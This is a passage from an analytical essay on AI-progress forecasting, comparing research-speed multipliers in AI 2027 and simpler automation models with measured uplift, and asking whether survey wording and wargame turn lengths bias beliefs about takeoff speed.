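The uplift forecast did badly in the grading, partly because its starting point was wrong. The AI Futures Project explained that it wrote *AI 2027* before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed developers down, so the scenario set uplift too high for early 2025. The team's estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. Uplift had grown considerably, but from a lower base than the scenario assumed. Most of the acceleration METR found came after the period that the February grading covered.

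The five-month lead is less certain than it appears, because METR's figure must be converted before it can be compared with the scenario. The multipliers in *AI 2027* apply only to software, and on Cotra's assumptions a multiplier of 1.7 for overall progress corresponds to about 2.1 to 2.4 for software. The scenario's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and about 3 in January 2027, so 2.1 to 2.4 would put Anthropic roughly on schedule in November. But the scenario compares research with what people could do at the time without AI, while METR compares it with the past. People working without AI would now find progress harder, because the easier ideas have already been found. Cotra's labour uplift of 10 allows for this, and its square root, about 3.2, would put Anthropic a couple of months ahead.

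Converting a single percentage into dates can also mislead. If events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that *AI 2027* places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and staff to grow more slowly in future, and their model moved the first of these ranges to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Using a constant percentage also assumes that the pace of reality relative to the scenario never changes, and METR's result is a reason to doubt that.

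### A model with fewer parts

Some of the AI Futures Model's problems come from its 33 parameters, many of which nobody can measure. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative with eight parameters, which Kwa built in about 15 hours. Its median forecast does not depend on an explosive trend in time horizons. The model assumes that AI software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029.

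The model applies Amdahl's law to research labour. If AI can do a share *f* of the tasks, labour uplift is 1/(1 − *f*), so 99% automation gives an uplift of 100. The share rises along an S-shaped curve as AI improves but never reaches 100%.

Because experiments need chips, research speeds up by less than the uplift. Its pace is proportional to the uplift raised to a power, between about 0.1 and 0.35 in Kwa's ranges. At 99% automation, with the same staff and chips, software would improve only 1.6 to 5 times as fast as with no automation. Progress in the model stays rapid largely because companies keep adding computing power.

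Kwa's model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it leaves out the main source of the largest multipliers in *AI 2027*. It also leaves out possible extra investment from a growing economy. Kwa offers the model as a forecast of when AI automates research, not of how fast takeoff goes afterwards. Most of its simplifications make progress slower, but the way it combines labour and computing power makes progress faster. The forecast dates depend mostly on how quickly ideas become harder to find and how much better AI must get to automate more tasks.

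Its forecast of 2032 is about five years later than the date the AI Futures Project predicted in November, but it still does not predict slow change. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

Kwa could not test the model on earlier years, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. Data from late 2026 allow a first, rough test. The model begins 2026 with AI doing 25% to 50% of research tasks, for a labour uplift of 1.33 to 2. With every setting in the middle of its range, it would have reached about 55% by October, an uplift of a little over 2. Cotra estimates an uplift of 10, which corresponds to 90% of tasks, so if that estimate is even roughly right, Kwa's model was too slow.

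Cotra gets 10 by assuming that labour and experiments matter equally, which amounts to a power of 0.5. Making software improve 2.5 times as fast takes a labour uplift of about 14 with Kwa's highest power, 0.35, and nearly 100 with a power of 0.2. A hundredfold uplift in October 2026 is very hard to believe. So METR's result suggests that labour matters more than the lower part of Kwa's range allows, unless AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

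### Why a multiplier near 2 can't test one of 250

Measurements can therefore rule out some assumptions about the present, but they are much less useful for checking the later stages of takeoff, where *AI 2027* assumes multipliers of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher and 250 for a superintelligent one.

Amdahl's law shows why. The table assumes that AI can't speed up some fixed share of research, and gives the speed-up the rest would need to produce a given multiplier. The last column repeats the takeoff times calculated earlier from the *AI 2027* figures with the multiplier capped.

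| Share AI can't speed up | Speed-up of the rest, for a multiplier of 3 | Speed-up of the rest, for a multiplier of 6 | Highest possible multiplier | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 | 13.5 | 10 | 12 years |
| 1% | 3.1 | 6.3 | 100 | 1.7 years |

One case leads to a takeoff of less than two years and the other to a takeoff of twelve years, but they look almost the same at a multiplier of 3, which is about where Anthropic may be now. Telling them apart would require knowing whether AI had made the other tasks 3.1 or 3.9 times as fast, and staff surveys are not nearly that accurate.

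According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is useful evidence against an early ceiling, though Anthropic redacted the details. It is little help in judging whether there is a ceiling of 10 or 20, because a company could keep accelerating for a year without reaching it.

The cases become easier to distinguish as AI improves. By the time the multiplier reaches 6, the rest of the work has to go more than twice as fast in the case with a fixed 10% share as in the other, and researchers would probably notice that they were spending most of their time on the same few tasks that AI couldn't speed up. If the multiplier kept rising smoothly past 10, the fixed share would have to be below 10%. Anyone who waited for that evidence before preparing would have little time left if the takeoff was the short one.

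### How a six-week delay becomes two or three days

Governments and companies already use these models to judge policies. On 30 November 2026, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had announced a delay in training the company's next model. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the next one.

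In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The most important assumption behind the figure is that research continues. Anthropic's staff and their existing AI systems can spend the six weeks looking for better algorithms, and the January run can use whatever they find. The resulting model will arrive later than the one Anthropic would have started training in November, but it will be better. If all research stopped for six weeks, the delay would presumably be about six weeks.

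The delay slows research in the model because of a change made in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made the model simulate the training that a company needs before it can benefit from software improvements, which had previously taken effect without a new training run. A late run now leaves researchers working with an older assistant. The estimated loss of two to three days is 5% to 7% of six weeks, which is roughly what would result if using the older assistant made research 5% to 7% slower over that time. If the new assistant would have made research 30% faster, the loss would be about ten days.

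The estimate also covers a single delay. Lifland predicts that the 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic kept it throughout takeoff, would postpone a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The waiting period postpones these milestones more than the longer pretraining delay does because it applies to every new model. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and covered even small improvements.

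All of these figures come from a model in which better software drives most of the progress and AI increasingly does the research. Someone who thinks that new capabilities come mainly from very large training runs would expect a six-week delay to set them back by much closer to six weeks. The outcome won't show which view is right, because nobody will see when the same capabilities would have arrived if Anthropic had started training in November.

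## Whether formats bias the communities that use them

Whether Anthropic loses days or weeks to the delay depends on the model, and forecasters choose a model before they see its result. A community's usual format may therefore bias its forecasts. AI-safety forecasters may expect explosive progress partly because they write scenarios month by month and multiply research speeds, while national-security and economic analysts may expect slow change partly because they use long turns, fixed technology and adoption curves.

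For this charge to hold, four premises have to be true:

1. The format largely determines the pace.
2. The people who use a format seldom revisit it.
3. They or their readers later repeat the pace as a finding.
4. Each community chose its format for reasons unrelated to evidence about speed, such as the length of a session, a sponsor's wishes or officials' planning cycles.

The claim that formats bias the communities that use them holds only if all four conditions are met. If people quickly corrected bad formats, an arbitrary first choice would do little lasting harm. If they had chosen their formats on good evidence, those formats would reflect what they know, and it would be unfair to call that a bias.

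### Whether the format determines the pace

The best experimental evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. In one question, respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of them, chosen at random, saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each. The other half saw three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each.

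The two groups should have held much the same beliefs, but in 2023 the forecasts from people who named years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and those from people who named probabilities reached it after 34. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the two surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to an earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate.

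An even larger gap appeared when the researchers asked about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about every task, and 774 answered the one about every occupation.

| Survey year | Respondents | Even chance that AI can do every task | Even chance that AI can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
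| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An AI that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the forecast dates for the two should be close. Both versions of the question included instructions to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. But only the version about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the version about occupations had respondents first consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. The earlier version of the paper adds that some respondents may have considered adoption anyway. If so, the gap partly reflects the old dispute about diffusion, which the difference in wording reproduced within one profession.

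*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already reported this gap in the 2016 survey, with much later dates for full automation of labour. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 survey of 289 authors with the same choice between naming years and naming probabilities. It found that the date also varied somewhat with the method of combining the answers.

The 2023 respondents also answered questions about takeoff. The median respondent gave about an even chance to the argument that AI doing research would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. But the median probability that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of matching them was only 10%. The questions differ in substance as well as wording, so comparing the answers is not a clean test of the effect of wording. Still, the same researchers could look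 like believers in explosive progress or like sceptics, depending on which answer is quoted.

These answers are three years old and of little use as current forecasts, but their age matters less for what they show about framing. In early 2026, the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

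*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), a newer survey on a different subject, found no such effect. In May 2024, it asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would have experiences of its own. It used the same two styles of question, and the median forecasts did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.88). Answers varied so widely that they could hide a moderate effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that the 17-year gap applies to every question about AI.

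The surveys also measure people's quick answers, made without a model. Forecasters who have spent months on a question should be harder to sway. When FutureSearch and the *AI 2027* forecasters filled in the same list of gaps, their median dates were still years apart. A format can move a forecast by decades, but people who have worked out their own numbers still seem able to disagree widely when they use the same one.

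### Experiments on time in wargames

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the length of a turn in a game about AGI. The nearest evidence comes from games about nuclear crises, and most of it varies something other than game time. In *Is hostile behavior intuitive or deliberative?*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues put players of a simple conflict game under time pressure or make them wait before choosing, which changes how long the players think but not how much time passes in the game.

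The simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence*, where AI models played the leaders, come closer. Deadlines made OpenAI's GPT-5.2 escalate much further but hardly changed how far Claude Sonnet 4 was willing to go. On the paper's escalation scale, 125 is nuclear posturing and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, while Claude Sonnet 4's was about 850 in both. GPT-5.2 also lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines.

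Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline, because each deadline came with its own scenario. A game about a regime's survival might make players more aggressive than a game about an alliance, with or without a time limit.

Some older evidence comes from games with human players. In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1964) compared three RAND games about European crises and concluded that a game's structure can "dictate the pace of escalation". Players could communicate with the other side only through formal messages that the controllers screened. Waiting reduced their options and looked like weakness, so they tended to make a few small moves and then a very large one. Averch and Lavin thought a real crisis might escalate much more slowly, because governments have many more ways to talk.

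One game lasted two afternoons, another five mornings and the third two weeks, yet players made similar moves in all three. This suggests extra playing time mattered less than the limits on communication. But the designers also changed the crisis and the rules between games, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one change.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found that AI players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new nuclear weapons. When the designers told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms, the players used the weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't separate the explanations. Their results are still a reason to be cautious about attributing escalation to a game's time rules, since the goals players receive may matter as much.

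### Whether anyone revisits it

The *AI 2027* team has often revised its beliefs without changing the scenario's dates. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication that median had moved to 2028, but the team kept the earlier date, partly because "it would be annoying to change" (*Introducing AI 2027*).

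Kokotajlo then kept revising his estimate. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median was the end of 2029 in August 2025, about 2030 in November, and December 2030 in January 2026. Later in 2026, the project's forecasts moved earlier again. The scenario still has its superhuman coder in March 2027, so people who read it today see what its lead author believed in 2024.

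Forecasters can also change the arrival date without changing the pace. They can move the arrival of a superhuman coder from 2027 to 2030 and still put superintelligence nine months later. The charge of bias is mostly about such intervals, so frequent changes to a median date are weaker evidence of open-mindedness about pace than they seem.

Game designers sometimes change the length of turns or the starting date. The Intelligence Rising team tried one-year turns before settling on two-year turns, and the animal advocates in Warsaw started their version of the AI Futures Project's exercise in 2029 instead of 2027. Averch and Lavin's colleagues redesigned their game after each run.

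Institutions can also change their timetables in response to evidence about how fast AI is advancing. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of researchers wrote for governments, was meant to be annual. Sarma and colleagues note that it needed two extra updates in late 2025 because AI was advancing too fast for that schedule.

The premise is therefore more accurate for finished scenarios and wargames than for the people who write them. Those people can change their minds in an afternoon, but rewriting a scenario or retraining facilitators can take months.

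### When a setting becomes a finding

In two examples described earlier, Axios treated years of Intelligence Rising games as validation of fears about a race, and a player in Warsaw left a game convinced that the window for influencing AI was closing.

The same thing can happen to a set of predefined speeds of AI progress, as a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute shows. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and independently develops cancer cures. The institute then announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

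*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to presenting the results as probabilities. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would later pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. This differs from the probability that a scenario will come true, because a world could be closest to the rapid scenario without any cure for cancer. The estimates also depend on how much the experts expect the panel to agree. If everyone is 60% sure that progress will be moderate and expects the whole panel to agree in 2030, the average predicted share for moderate progress might be 60%. If they expect the panel to split, the average could be quite different, even though they are just as sure about progress. The institute later changed the report to match the question it had asked.

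Readers of *AI 2027* who know that the most likely year is not the median can still quote the wrong number. The AI Futures Project's January 2026 post also listed the date its model gives when every setting is at its median, which can differ significantly from the median date.

Some national-security researchers have used exercise results carefully. Sarma and colleagues cite RAND's exercises to show that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, not as evidence of how much time there will be.

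A widely repeated pace may also become self-fulfilling. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about the number of components on a chip and became a timetable for the whole industry. Companies invested to keep up because they expected their rivals to do the same. A forecast of AGI by 2027 could similarly attract money and researchers. If progress then sped up, the forecast would look better than its reasoning justified, and it would be harder to test the premise by checking whether forecasts came true.

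### Why designers chose their formats

Practical needs influence wargames. Averch and Lavin limited one game to two afternoons because some of the people they wanted could not have attended a longer one. In *Wargame Pathologies*, a CNA and Naval War College study of how games fail, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) warn against scenarios that are too large for the session or that end before players see the results of their decisions. The easiest way to avoid both problems is to have few turns and make each one long. A designer who follows this sound advice may slow AI progress in the scenario without having any opinion about how fast it will be in reality.

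Sponsors could have a similar influence. Weuve and colleagues warn that sponsors sometimes have aims they can't state openly for political reasons, and that a game can have a predetermined outcome without anyone intending it. Readers therefore have reason to ask who paid for an exercise and what they hoped to hear. However, this warning isn't evidence that any sponsor chose the speed of a game about AGI, and no published account seems to describe a sponsor doing so.

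Other choices did depend on views about speed, including the original date of *AI 2027*, the near date of RAND's crises, and the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor allow for diffusion. The Intelligence Rising designers had mixed motives.

The premise is therefore true of some turn lengths and session plans, but not of much of the work on each side. The economists' adoption delays and the safety forecasters' multipliers both come from attempts to estimate a speed, sometimes with poor data.

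### The reply that format follows belief

Defenders of the forecasters can argue that a community's usual format reflects what its members already believed about the pace of change, rather than causing those beliefs. People who expect AI to transform the world in a year write in months because a yearly chapter would skip everything they care about, while people who expect change to take forty years use longer intervals because monthly coverage would take 480 chapters.

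Kokotajlo's history supports this, since he reached a fast takeover in yearly steps before he wrote in monthly ones. Disagreements within communities support it too. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. If a shared format largely determined their beliefs, they should agree more.

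The communities also don't divide consistently by format. Existential-risk researchers at Cambridge built the game with two-year rounds, while RAND, a national-security institution, runs exercises in which a week passes between turns. METR, which many people would consider part of the AI-safety community, used half-day turns and mainly learned how much its staff would have to wait. Epoch's economic model moves in yearly steps and still produces explosive growth.

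Some of the apparent disagreement about pace arises because forecasters are predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues point out that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists usually forecast when it will change the economy.

The reply defends authors well, but it doesn't cover their audiences. Unlike Kokotajlo, who chose monthly chapters, a minister who plays a game for an afternoon doesn't choose the length of its turns and may have no firm belief about takeoff. The survey results suggest that such people are the easiest to influence. Even if a format follows from its designer's belief, it can pass that belief on to players as if they had reached it themselves. The accusation that formats created two opposed communities is mostly wrong, but the narrower complaint that they influence newcomers and officials is plausible and largely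 untested.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to run one scenario at several speeds. If players want the same policy whether a rival model appears in two weeks or two years, the lesson they draw doesn't depend on the scenario's pace. But the same number of runs would then cover fewer scenarios. RAND had spread 52 runs over nine scenarios by October 2025. With four runs at each of three speeds, 48 runs would cover only four scenarios. Adding two speeds to a written scenario would be more like writing two more books, and the *AI 2027* team found even a one-year shift too much trouble.

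Publishing the pace as an input takes much less effort. Designers could state on a game's first page how many months a turn covers, how quickly AI improves in that time, how many times a government can act before AI doubles in ability, and why they chose those numbers. The main drawback is that some designers would be embarrassed to admit they chose the pace to fit a four-hour session.

Forecasters can also ask about the pace directly. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records on forecasting questions, to imagine that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance that AI progress would then become more than three times as fast. This separates the date of the milestone from the speed that follows, so a person can doubt one and accept the other. But the sample was small,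 and the answers might change with the wording, as they did in the larger surveys.

For surveys in general, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range of dates rather than a single median year. A range is harder to put in a headline. Publishing the results for each wording side by side would also help, because an average of 17 and 34 years hides that respondents' answers depended on the wording.

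Turns of variable length are another option. Tom Russell, a designer of historical wargames, writes in *Player-Driven Time Pressures* that a fixed number of turns pushes an attacker to achieve something before the last one. In most of Russell's own games, a turn has no fixed length in hours. Averch and Lavin's players complained that sticking to their plans was unrealistic when the controllers moved the calendar forward by more than a little, because real leaders would keep changing their plans. An AGI game could address this by having players list the events that would make them reconsider, such as a stolen model or a failed safety test. The controllers would then stop the clock when one occurred. This requires skilled controllers, and a session might run out of time before anything important happens.

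Forecasting the order of events before their dates avoids some false precision. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments prepare to rethink their plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when it does more than half of AI research. Such triggers work whether the event comes next month or in ten years. But a government that knows only the order can't tell whether it will have time to respond between one trigger and the next, and some preparations have to start years before they are needed. Forecasting only the order also loses detail. Lifland defended the specificity of *AI 2027* to AXRP, arguing that although vague claims are more likely to be true, working through a specific hypothesis is valuable even when it is unlikely.

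### An experiment on format and belief

A fair test has to vary the format without letting people choose the one that suits their beliefs. Researchers could recruit AI-safety forecasters, national-security analysts and economists. Before play, each participant would estimate how many months will pass between the arrival of a superhuman coder and that of a superhuman AI researcher, and say what turn length would suit a game about that period. If those who expect a fast takeoff prefer short turns, people do choose formats that match their beliefs.

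The researchers then randomly assign each session turns of one month, six months or two years, regardless of those preferences. Every session has six rounds, with the same AI advances in the same order and the same number of policy actions. Only the turn length differs, so the story covers six months, three years or twelve years. The designers would have to leave out elections and anything else with a fixed date. Participants repeat their estimate right after the game and again three months later.

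Let *B* be a participant's estimate before the game, *A* the estimate afterwards and *T* the length of a turn. The researchers could fit

log *A* = *a* + *b* log *B* + *c* log *T*

Here *b* measures how closely players stick to their prior beliefs, and *c* measures how much turn length shifts their estimates. Players are assigned turn lengths at random, so differences in prior belief should not distort *c*. If *c* is zero, turn length had no effect. If it is 0.1, players with two-year turns give estimates about 37% longer than similar players with monthly turns, since 24^0.1 is about 1.37. If it is 0.3, their estimates are about 2.6 times as long, which would be a serious problem for any exercise meant to inform officials.

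Ten sessions for each combination of community and turn length, with six players each, would take 90 sessions and 540 people. That is a lot of players, but *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used 580 in a wargame about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. Players in the same session influence one another, so the unit of analysis has to be the session. With 30 sessions at each turn length, a comparison of the shortest and longest turns would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations between session averages, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

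A reading experiment would be much cheaper. Researchers could give several hundred people the same takeoff story, with the same events on the same dates, divided into either monthly or yearly chapters. Readers would then estimate how likely such a takeoff is. This would test whether shorter time steps make a fast takeoff easier to believe.

AI players would be cheaper still, and League and Dawson have already proposed a suitable method for their own question, which is to hold the model version and scenario fixed, change the rules, and run the game a few hundred times. That could reveal faulty rules before any humans play. It would be poor evidence about human beliefs, though, and models sometimes reproduce history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier. A model trained on *AI 2027* might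 likewise introduce superintelligence on the dates given there, however long the turns are.

The human experiment is limited too, because it measures the effect of only one afternoon. Someone who has written monthly scenarios for years might barely react to a single game with two-year turns, which could mean either that formats have little influence or that the monthly format influenced them long ago. Repeating the experiment with students new to the subject, and following them as they join different communities, would help to separate these explanations, but it would take years.
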